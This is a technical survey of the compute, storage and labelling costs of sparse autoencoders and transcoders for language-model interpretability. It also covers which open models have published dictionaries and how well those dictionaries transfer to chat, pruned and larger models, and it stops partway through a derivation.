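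For a single layer, however, training one of the 36 SAEs takes $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, while running the whole model takes $8.2 \times 10^{18}$. Stopping the model at the chosen layer saves some of this, but for a middle or late layer, producing activations still takes most of the compute. Training each further dictionary on the same activations takes comparatively little compute.

### Why Gemma Scope cost about a thousand times more

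For Gemma Scope, the 2024 collection for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues trained over 2,000 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. This took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3's training is usually put at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$, nearly a thousand times the estimate for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the gap comes from the number of SAEs and the amount of training data. Gemma Scope has about 56 times as many SAEs as the 36 in the estimate, and most of its compute went to SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as in the estimate. Together these differences account for a factor of about 900. The average SAE size, weighted by tokens, was roughly the same in both.

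The comparison is between a whole collection and one model at one sparsity setting. The full *Qwen-Scope* collection contains 544 SAEs for seven models and took about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, calculated by the same method. Gemma Scope still took nearly 80 times as many, mainly because it used more tokens.

Gemma Scope also provides a check on the formula. For the widths, layers and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, the formula gives about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations for one sparsity setting. They trained about five settings for each combination, so the total is around $6 \times 10^{22}$, close to the figure they reported.

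At the other extreme, a small experiment costs about a dollar. An example would be training six SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. Training the SAEs takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and running the model takes $2.6 \times 10^{17}$. An H100 could do this in under 15 minutes, for a little over half a dollar at the price assumed above. Small jobs rarely use a chip that efficiently, so one dollar is a reasonable estimate. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that 50 million tokens are enough to preserve the model's predictions, but a stable list of features requires more.

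### Storing activations

Training the SAEs for Gemma Scope required storing about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. One site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B accounts for about 100 tebibytes of this, at 8 billion tokens and 32-bit precision. In announcing Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team reported using roughly 110 petabytes of storage, about five times as much, for dictionaries with more than a trillion parameters in total.

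Instead of storing activations, developers can rerun the language model whenever they need them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them try new sparsity settings and retrain SAEs at will. They note that generating activations during training would be better if disk space were limited, the disks were too slow, or the developers knew all their settings in advance.

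Disk speed matters because SAEs are shallow and process their training data quickly. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that pace, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, and many SAEs were training at once. Lieberum and colleagues therefore had groups of training jobs share servers, which read each batch from disk once and passed it to every job in the group.

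A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, ICML 2026), suggests that much of this data was unnecessary. It separates the total number of training tokens from the number of distinct activations among them. Beyond a fairly small number of distinct activations, repeating stored ones worked about as well as adding new ones. The paper recommends finding the smallest set for which this holds and reusing it for the rest of training. In experiments on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, this cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality. The 295 terabytes estimated for Qwen3-8B would shrink to between 5 and 37.

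Repeating activations reduces the number of times the language model has to run, but training each dictionary still takes $6PT$ operations. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the dictionary might also have different features from one trained on fresh data. This risk is untested. The measures that Koriagin and colleagues name include reconstruction, automated interpretability and sparse probing, none of which shows whether the two dictionaries have the same features.

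### Why dictionaries that span layers cost more

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs more weights per feature than an ordinary transcoder, because each feature has a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. With $F$ features in each of $L$ layers, the number of weights is

$$P_{\text{CLT}} = nF\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

The first term covers the encoders. The second covers the decoders and grows with the square of the number of layers. A CLT for Qwen3-8B with 65,536 features per layer would have 188 billion weights, almost ten times as many as the 36 separate SAEs. Without shortcuts, the training compute rises by the same factor.

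Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for two Gemma 2 models. For the 2B model, a CLT with 2 million features in total, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 210 H100-hours. For the 9B model, a CLT with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 H100-hours. At 2.50 dollars per H100-hour, training would cost about 525 dollars for the 2B model and 9,600 dollars for the 9B model. The 9B run would cost 18 times as much because it uses more features and tokens, and the model is wider and deeper.

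Although CLTs cost more per feature, Ameisen and colleagues found that, at equal training cost, CLTs did better than separate transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. This is because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. But CLTs are harder to engineer. In the researchers' setup, a CLT moves more data between chips than separate transcoders do, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model, so the connection between chips can become the bottleneck. They add that another group might reasonably find separate transcoders easier or cheaper.

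McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute for multi-layer dictionaries so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square. They used a version of Gao and colleagues' sparse kernels, which are low-level routines that skip multiplications by zero. Training an SAE involves six large matrix operations that each take about the same compute. The encoder's forward pass has to include every feature, since nobody knows in advance which ones will be active. The other five operations can use the active features alone, so in theory the kernels reduce compute by up to a factor of six. The saving is larger for a CLT because most of its weights are in the decoders, where nearly all the computation would otherwise be for inactive features.

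The kernels don't reduce the number of weights, so McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many chips. They also saved time by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries, which train faster and are easier to run in parallel. Joining these dictionaries directly gave many near-copies of the same feature, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a feature, excluded the most similar one in each later layer. Many of the decoder directions in one such crosscoder stayed fairly close to their initial directions throughout training, which suggests that the single-layer features were a good starting point.

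Even with these savings, Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five sizes, it includes crosscoders that cover four layers each, which keeps the number of layer pairs small.

### Early scaling laws

In 2024, nobody knew how many features a large model would need. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to find out by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4, and fitting curves to the results. When they chose the best size for each compute budget on GPT-4, the FVU followed

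$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute for the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The exponent is small, so improvement is slow. Ten times more compute reduces the second term by about 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times more. The first term, 0.09, is error that no amount of compute would remove if the curve continued to hold.

They fitted a second formula to SAEs that had trained until they stopped improving. With 32 features active per token, it simplifies to roughly

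$$L(M) \approx 0.20 + 1.5\,M^{-0.16}$$

for a dictionary of $M$ features. Doubling the number of features lowers the second term by about 11%. The floor is higher here because 32 features can only describe so much of an activation, and it falls when more features can be active. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise in the activations.

Larger dictionaries also need more tokens to finish training. For a dictionary with $M$ features, the number of tokens grew as about $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so doubling the number of features roughly triples the total compute. Gao and colleagues note that this pattern must eventually break, because each feature would receive less and less training data. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed L0.

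The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Training stopped before the SAE converged because compute was limited. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That is a large loss for a dictionary of this size, but it comes from replacing the full activation and would not affect an edit that adds the reconstruction error back.

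Inactive features also wasted compute and storage at this scale. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million features, but only 12 million ever became active, so nearly two-thirds were useless. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features became inactive without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and adding the extra loss term mentioned above.

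The token budget of *Qwen-Scope* looks small under these laws. In one set of experiments by Gao and colleagues, SAEs with between 2,048 and 65,536 features took 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on size and learning rate. The Qwen SAEs have at least 32,000 features and were trained on 0.5 billion tokens. This doesn't show that they are poor, because a dictionary can be useful before it has converged and the language models were different.

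The scaling laws also describe reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for how useful the features are. Gao and colleagues warned that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not entirely fair, since a larger dictionary can reconstruct more easily whether or not its features are better. Paulo and Belrose later found that wider dictionaries agree less across training runs with different random seeds, which is another reason not to judge the benefit of extra compute by reconstruction error alone.

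### Sharing dictionaries between layers and splitting them into experts

Training fewer dictionaries saves compute. Ghilardi and colleagues trained one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers, because activations in neighbouring layers tend to point in similar directions. They measured the average angle between activations for every pair of layers, merged the most similar layers step by step, and chose the smallest number of groups that kept the layers within each group reasonably close. They then trained each SAE on activations from randomly chosen layers in its group. Grouping $L$ layers into $G$ groups reduces the total compute from $A + LT_{\text{SAE}}$ to $A + GT_{\text{SAE}}$, where $A$ is the compute needed to produce the activations and $T_{\text{SAE}}$ is the compute needed to train one SAE.

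They tested this on three Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Groups | Compute with one SAE per layer | Compute with groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | $1.34 \times 10^{18}$ | $0.77 \times 10^{18}$ | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | $4.73 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.21 \times 10^{18}$ | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | $12.48 \times 10^{18}$ | $5.77 \times 10^{18}$ | 53.7% |

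Sharing one SAE across a group of layers raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 0.015. Replacing one layer's activation with the grouped SAE's reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by about 6%, compared with between 5 and 6% for an SAE trained on that layer alone. Training a smaller SAE for every layer on the same reduced budget did more harm than sharing, increasing the loss by 7 to 8%.

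Grouping loses some detail because a feature in a shared SAE has one direction for the whole group, so it can't represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. It is also not yet known whether the savings hold for larger models, whose layers may group differently.

Another approach is to use only part of the dictionary on each token. Gao and colleagues expected large savings from combining SAEs with mixture-of-experts designs. Switch autoencoders do this by dividing the features among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and using a router to pick one expert for each activation. With 16 experts of equal size, the encoder does about a sixteenth of the work, but the weights take up the same amount of memory. Each expert learns only from the activations it receives, so if a common feature appears in activations sent to several experts, each may have to learn its own copy, which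 leaves less room for other features.

### Labelling the features

Labelling can cost more than training. One sparsity setting for Qwen3-8B has 36 × 65,536 features, or about 2.4 million, too many for people to read through. Ghilardi and colleagues, citing Paulo and colleagues, note that labelling can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model writes the descriptions.

In their procedure, a language model read twenty 32-token excerpts for each feature, half of which activated it, and wrote an explanation. A second model then used the explanation to judge which excerpts would activate the feature and whether highlighted tokens were responsible. Because this was expensive, they did it for only 64 randomly chosen features in each SAE.

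The excerpts for all the features in the Qwen3-8B estimate would total about 1.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 1 dollar per million tokens, reading them would cost about 1,500 dollars, compared with about 90 dollars for training the SAEs. A model ten times cheaper would reduce the reading cost to about 150 dollars. The instructions, written explanations and scoring would cost extra.

Checking explanations thoroughly with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a much cheaper method for part of their work. This method describes a feature as a set of short token sequences, some with wildcards. It needs no large language model, but it captures only simple patterns. When they ran GPT-2 small with feature values predicted from these descriptions, the best result was better than guessing each token from the one before it, but most of what the SAE could reconstruct remained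 unexplained.

A researcher who studies one behaviour can avoid most of the expense by labelling only the features that are active on the relevant prompts. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so with 50 active features per token in each layer, a ten-token prompt activates at most 18,000 different features. At the same assumed price, the excerpts for all of them would cost about $12.

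## Which models have dictionaries

Downloading a finished dictionary avoids nearly all of these costs, so researchers have a strong reason to choose models that already have a published one. The main public catalogue is Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features, read their automated labels and steer models with them. It lists 40 models but omits others, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8-27B, that have dictionaries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, can load any SAE that its users upload to Hugging Face. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same organisation runs Neuronpedia and SAELens.

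The table shows the main public dictionaries as of late 2026. Dense models use all their weights on every token, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. "Chat" includes models trained to reason at length before answering. "Three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

| Model | Design | Version | Layers and sites | Type | Released by | Date |
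|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Dense | Base | All; residual stream | SAE | Joseph Bloom | Early 2024 |
| Pythia-160M | Dense | Base | Layer 8; residual stream | SAE | SAEBench team | March 2025 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Dense | Base | All; three sites | SAE (Gemma Scope) | Google DeepMind | July 2024 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Dense | Base | Layers 10, 22 and 34; residual stream | SAE (Gemma Scope) | Google DeepMind | 2024 |
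| Gemma 2 2B | Dense | Base | All; MLP | Cross-layer transcoder | Anthropic Fellows | By November 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | Base | All; three sites | SAE (Llama Scope) | OpenMOSS | October 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | Chat | Layer 19 | SAE | Goodfire | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Dense | Chat | Seven layers; residual stream | SAE | Andy Arditi | 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dense | Chat | Layer 50; residual stream | SAE | Goodfire | January 2025 |
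| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | MoE | Chat | Layer 37 | SAE | Goodfire | April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | Chat | At least layers 11 and 15; residual stream | SAE | Goodfire, Andy Arditi | August and September 2025 |
| Qwen3-4B and other Qwen3 sizes | Dense | Chat | All; MLP | Transcoder | Hanna and Piotrowski | 2025 |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Dense | Base and chat | All; three sites | SAE, transcoder; cross-layer transcoder for 270M and 1B only | Google DeepMind | December 2025 |
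| Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | Dense | Base | All; residual stream | SAE (*Qwen-Scope*) | Alibaba | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | Chat | All; residual stream | SAE (*Qwen-Scope*) | Alibaba | May 2026 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | Base | All; residual stream | SAE (*Qwen-Scope*) | Alibaba | May 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | Dense | Not stated | One layer each; residual stream | SAE | David Chanin | By June 2026 |
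| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | Dense | Base | One layer each; residual stream | SAE | David Chanin, Bartosz Cywinski | By June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Dense | Chat | All 64 layers | SAE, code only | An individual | 2026 |

OpenMOSS is a team at Fudan University, Goodfire is an interpretability company, and the Anthropic Fellows are researchers in an Anthropic programme. The table covers models that generate text one token at a time. DLM-Scope provides SAEs for diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps.

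### Partial coverage

A model may have dictionaries but not the one an experiment needs. Gemma 3 has the fullest coverage, and Chanin and colleagues count more than 64 million features across ten models. However, the widest SAEs, with a million features, cover only the residual stream at four layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues also trained copies with different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a feature recurs, but only at those four layers and for one combination of width and sparsity. Researchers who need a cross-layer transcoder for the 27B model have to train it themselves.

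*Qwen-Scope* provides dictionaries for one site in every layer of its seven models. A researcher can steer Qwen3.5-9B with its features, but needs a transcoder from another source to follow a computation through the MLPs. The SAEs for the two MoE models have either about 32,000 features and an L0 of 50, or about 128,000 features and an L0 of 100. Because width and sparsity change together, a researcher cannot separate the effects of width and sparsity by comparing the two types of SAE.

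Online tools can cover less of a model than the downloadable files do. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 SAEs that Neuronpedia had recently added, each for a single layer. Three come from *Qwen-Scope*. For Qwen3.5-9B, visitors to the site could browse layer 15, but the other 31 layers were available only as files. Labels can also arrive late. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and at the end of January Neuronpedia was still uploading labels and example texts, which it expected to finish by mid-February.

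### Large models and new architectures

Above 35 billion parameters, the dictionaries in the table cover one layer per model. Llama 3.3 70B has one at layer 50 of 80. DeepSeek R1 has two at layer 37 of 61, one for reasoning in general and one for mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents these as the first public dictionaries for a model of that size. Most independent researchers cannot run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. These help people interpret the features, but intervening on them still requires running the model. OpenMOSS published SAEs in February 2025 for a smaller alternative, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs, according to Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*.

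Neuronpedia lists nothing for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or MiMo-V2.6, which belong to the leading open-weight families. It lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but none of the SAE releases on the site is named for that model. The list is incomplete, so someone may have uploaded a dictionary for one of these models that it doesn't include, though a full suite is less likely to be missing.

The main obstacle is probably running the model to collect activations, rather than the size of the dictionary. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 552 billion parameters for that model, a newer member of the DeepSeek V4 family, plus 196 billion in a separate memory. At 16 bits each, the 552 billion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes, which would fill about 14 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model's hidden size is the same as Qwen3.5-27B's, so an SAE with the same number of features would be no larger than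 one for Qwen3.5-27B.

New architectures also make it less clear what to train a dictionary on. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (EasyDeL)*, a converted copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has four "hyper-connection" streams where an ordinary transformer has one residual stream. A separate SAE for each stream could miss features that spread across several. A joint SAE would take 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers as input. If both kinds of SAE had 16 features per input dimension, the joint one would need 16 times as many weights as an SAE for one stream.

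MoE layers complicate transcoders in a similar way. Each MLP layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 experts, from which a router picks six for each token, plus one that every token uses. A transcoder for the whole layer would have to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts. None of the transcoders in the table is for an MoE model. The residual-stream SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* avoid this problem because they describe the activation after the model adds the experts' outputs to the stream.

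### How long dictionaries take to appear

The delays below run from the release of a model's weights to the release of a dictionary for it. For Goodfire's dictionaries, they run to the last update on Hugging Face instead, so the true delays may be shorter.

| Model | Model released | Dictionary released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months |
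| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 December 2024 | By 11 January 2025 | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | By 21 April 2025 | 3 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | By 8 August 2025 | 3 days |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | May 2026 | About 12 months |
| Qwen3.5-9B | By March 2026 | May 2026 | About 2 months |

The shortest delay was for gpt-oss-20b, but that dictionary covered a single layer and Goodfire labelled it a hackathon project. Andy Arditi's SAEs for that model, with 131,000 features each, followed in September, according to Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b*. Suites of dictionaries take longer, although a developer can start on its own model before releasing it. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope five weeks after Gemma 2 9B. The second Gemma Scope took nine months and included more model sizes, chat versions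 and dictionaries that span layers.

After a delay of nine to twelve months, a model may no longer be the newest in its family. By July 2026, two months after Alibaba published *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Neuronpedia already offered measurements of attention heads in the newer Qwen3.6-27B, but its release list includes no SAE for that model.

Tools for examining components cover more models because they require no training. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* reports ready-made pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models and 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10. Anyone with a model's weights can also ablate neurons and heads that have no page, starting the day the model is released.

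A fitted artifact that takes less compute to fit can also spread quickly. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, shows which concepts a model is representing at each token and needs a separate fit for every model. Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *Welcome to the J-Space* that, less than a week after the launch, Neuronpedia had the lens running on 12 models and offered fitted lenses for 36, the largest of them Llama 70B. That was nearly as many models as in Neuronpedia's whole catalogue, which had been growing since 2023.

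### Closed models

Companies have trained dictionaries on their closed models and published findings from them, but have not released the dictionaries. OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2 small, which Neuronpedia hosts, but not those for GPT-4. Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and later built a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers have also used a crosscoder with 10 million features to study attention heads, including one that counts the characters since the last line break. In 2025, Anthropic used dictionary features in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

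For its 2024 work on SAEs, Google DeepMind used the open Gemma 2 models rather than the closed Gemini models, partly so that others could repeat the experiments.

Even if a company released such a dictionary, outsiders with only API access could not intervene on the model. They could study the dictionary's weights, for example to see which features point in similar directions. But they would have to rely on the company's reports of what activates a feature and what clamping it does, so results from the largest models with dictionaries are the hardest to check.

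### Effects on research

Much of the evidence about dictionaries comes from a few small models. GPT-2 small, the Pythia models and Gemma 2 recur in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose, Poduval and colleagues, Duan, and Gerasimov and colleagues. A shortage of dictionaries cannot be the only reason, because Paulo and Belrose trained their own, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Small models take less compute to run, and results from a familiar model are easier to compare with earlier work.

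Some experiments depend on existing dictionaries, such as Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning in Qwen3. Hanna had helped to train the transcoders that Neuronpedia hosts for Qwen3-4B. Since early 2026, the circuit-tracer software has worked with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library if the user provides a short file that maps the model's parts. The software does not supply the transcoders.

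Because of benchmarks, later work keeps using the models and layers chosen early on. SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAE designs, uses SAEs from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, also uses Gemma 2. Researchers with a new SAE design have to train on the same layers as SAEBench to get comparable scores, and a high score there is weak evidence about the last layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Even on small models, new designs and further evaluations have qualitatively changed some of the earlier findings, according to a March 2025 note in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024).

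The choice of layer can be even narrower. The dictionary in the table for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50. Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced support for this model "by popular demand" and joked that it came just in time for researchers to answer their reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This suggests that researchers wanted larger models than the site had previously offered, though it doesn't show how many changed their plans because they had no dictionary.

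The supply of dictionaries also depends on a few organisations and people. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and OpenMOSS produced most of the suites that cover every layer of a model. David Chanin alone produced five of the releases on Neuronpedia's list, including the only ones for Gemma 4. The Gemma Scope 2 team had already lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research when it released the collection, so a third Gemma Scope may not follow.

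Services can also disappear. Goodfire used to offer its Llama 3.3 70B features through an API and an online demo, but a note added in February 2026 to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* marks both as deprecated. Researchers kept access to the features because Goodfire had also published the dictionary, so Neuronpedia could host it. They would have lost access if Goodfire had offered only an API.

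### Dictionaries that individuals train

Individuals now fill some of the gaps, sometimes before the developer does. The card for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* mentions an SAE that another user published for Qwen3.5-9B in March 2026, two months before *Qwen-Scope*. That earlier SAE covers the MLP output of layer 16 and was trained on about 50 million tokens. The SAE for Qwen3.5-4B covers the residual stream, which is the more common site for steering, and was trained on 200 million tokens. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* collection has no 4B model. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, from the user dams2005, offers residual-stream SAEs for an open reasoning model in a format SAELens can load.

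The most ambitious example is *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each SAE has 40,960 features, of which 50 are active on each token, and was trained on 110 million tokens of code. The FVU ranges from 0.06 to 0.23 across layers. By the cost model above, training the suite takes about 13 hours on one H100 and costs about $33, excluding the cost of having the model write part of the training text.

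The suite's creator built it for a narrow purpose, to speed up code generation with a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead for the large model to check. The dictionary's features help choose what information the draft model receives. Hiding the 1,000 features most relevant to code reduced the large model's acceptance rate for these guesses by 18.3%, while hiding random features had almost no effect. The features therefore contain useful information for this task, even though the suite was trained on only a fraction of the data used for *Qwen-Scope*.

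Specialising in code seems to have made the suite worse at reconstructing other text. On the model's written reasoning, reconstructions from a version the creator saved after 50 million tokens lowered a performance measure by 8.5%. After the remaining 60 million tokens of code, the drop was 16%. A researcher studying refusals or factual recall in Qwen3.8-27B could load the suite easily, but would need to test how well it reconstructs that kind of text before using it.

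## Reusing a dictionary on a different model

A dictionary that worked on several models would let researchers skip most of the training and keep their existing labels. How well a dictionary transfers depends on how closely the models are related. A chat model or a pruned copy starts from the original model's weights and largely keeps its coordinates, so the original's dictionary can run on it unchanged. Models of different sizes or from different families have different coordinates, so researchers first have to fit a map between them. Most tests of transfer measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations, and only a few check what happens when researchers ablate or clamp its features.

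### From a base model to its chat version

In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on base models also reconstruct the activations of the chat models derived from them. Google DeepMind found the same for Gemma 2 9B while building the first Gemma Scope. The team had the chat model write 1,024 replies, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from either a base-model SAE or a chat-model SAE. The base-model SAE increased the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAE did.

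The base SAEs compared less favourably on FVU. The team suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Lacking those new features would raise a base SAE's FVU without harming the predictions much. The comparison was also lenient on the base SAEs, because the team trained the chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat markers. Chat SAEs trained on real conversations might have beaten the base SAEs by more.

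Transfer can fail in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and inserted both into the tuned version. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two were nearly indistinguishable in reconstruction and loss. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE damaged the predictions more than the tuned SAE did, and the gap was large on replies that the tuned model had written itself. This is one model of an unusual type, and the replies were only 30 tokens long, so the exact layer may not carry over to ordinary chat models.

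Neither test measured a specific chat behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and the DeepMind team left targeted conversations to future work. Average loss is a poor measure of such behaviour, because a feature that determines whether the model refuses may matter on only a few tokens of a reply. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used fine-tuned dictionaries for the chat models instead of transferring dictionaries directly.

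### Pruned models

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest products in each row of a matrix. Neither method retrains the model afterwards.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) ran Google DeepMind's published SAEs on pruned copies of two Gemma models. It also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

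| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

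Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing dictionaries up to moderate sparsity. The FVU for Gemma 3 1B supports this, rising only from 0.011 to 0.024 when Wanda removes half the weights, but the pruned model's perplexity is 34,020, so it no longer works as a language model. A dictionary that can reconstruct the activations of a broken model is of little use to anyone who wants to intervene on its behaviour. Gemma 2 2B held up better, although its perplexity was anomalously high even before pruning, possibly because the test used short contexts. Magnitude pruning damaged the features more than Wanda did. On Gemma 3 1B, it cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, leaving fewer than half as many to ablate.

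Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and counted how many of the original features reappeared. When Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 67% of the features reappeared. They took this as strong evidence that features survive pruning, because SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared less than 4% of their features. However, they used seed 0 as the reference when comparing the original and pruned models. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, some features may match only because neither run moved them far from their starting directions. This could also help explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive much better than common ones (76% against 15% when magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights). Rare features receive the fewest training updates, so they would tend to stay closest to where they started.

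The best evidence about interventions on a pruned model comes from Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili's *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). They removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and compared the original Gemma Scope SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%, but the original damaged the model's predictions slightly less.

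Gupte and colleagues then used RAVEL, a test that changes one attribute of an entity by editing features and checks whether its other attributes stay the same. For example, an edit might change the country that the model associates with a city but not the language. The original SAE scored higher than the new one on all three attributes of Nobel laureates and lower on all three attributes of cities. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the new SAE. The original SAE did at least as well as the new one in two further tests, in which they set features to zero and used simple classifiers to see which concepts had disappeared from the activations. For this model and pruning method, retraining brought no clear benefit for interventions in the residual stream.

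### Mapping features to a larger model

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models in the same family. They paired Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B.

They started with one layer of the small model, A, and looked for the layer of the large model, B, whose activations were most closely related to it. They ran both models on the same web text and used the activations to fit two affine maps, one in each direction:

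$$T_{\uparrow}(h_A) = P_{\uparrow} h_A + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad T_{\downarrow}(h_B) = P_{\downarrow} h_B + b_{\downarrow}$$

Training minimised each map's prediction error. It also penalised any change in an activation after it was mapped to the other model and back.

To use A's dictionary on B, one maps B's activation down to A, runs the SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps collapse into a single SAE for B with the weights

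$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} P_{\downarrow}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} b_{\downarrow} + b_{\text{enc}}$$

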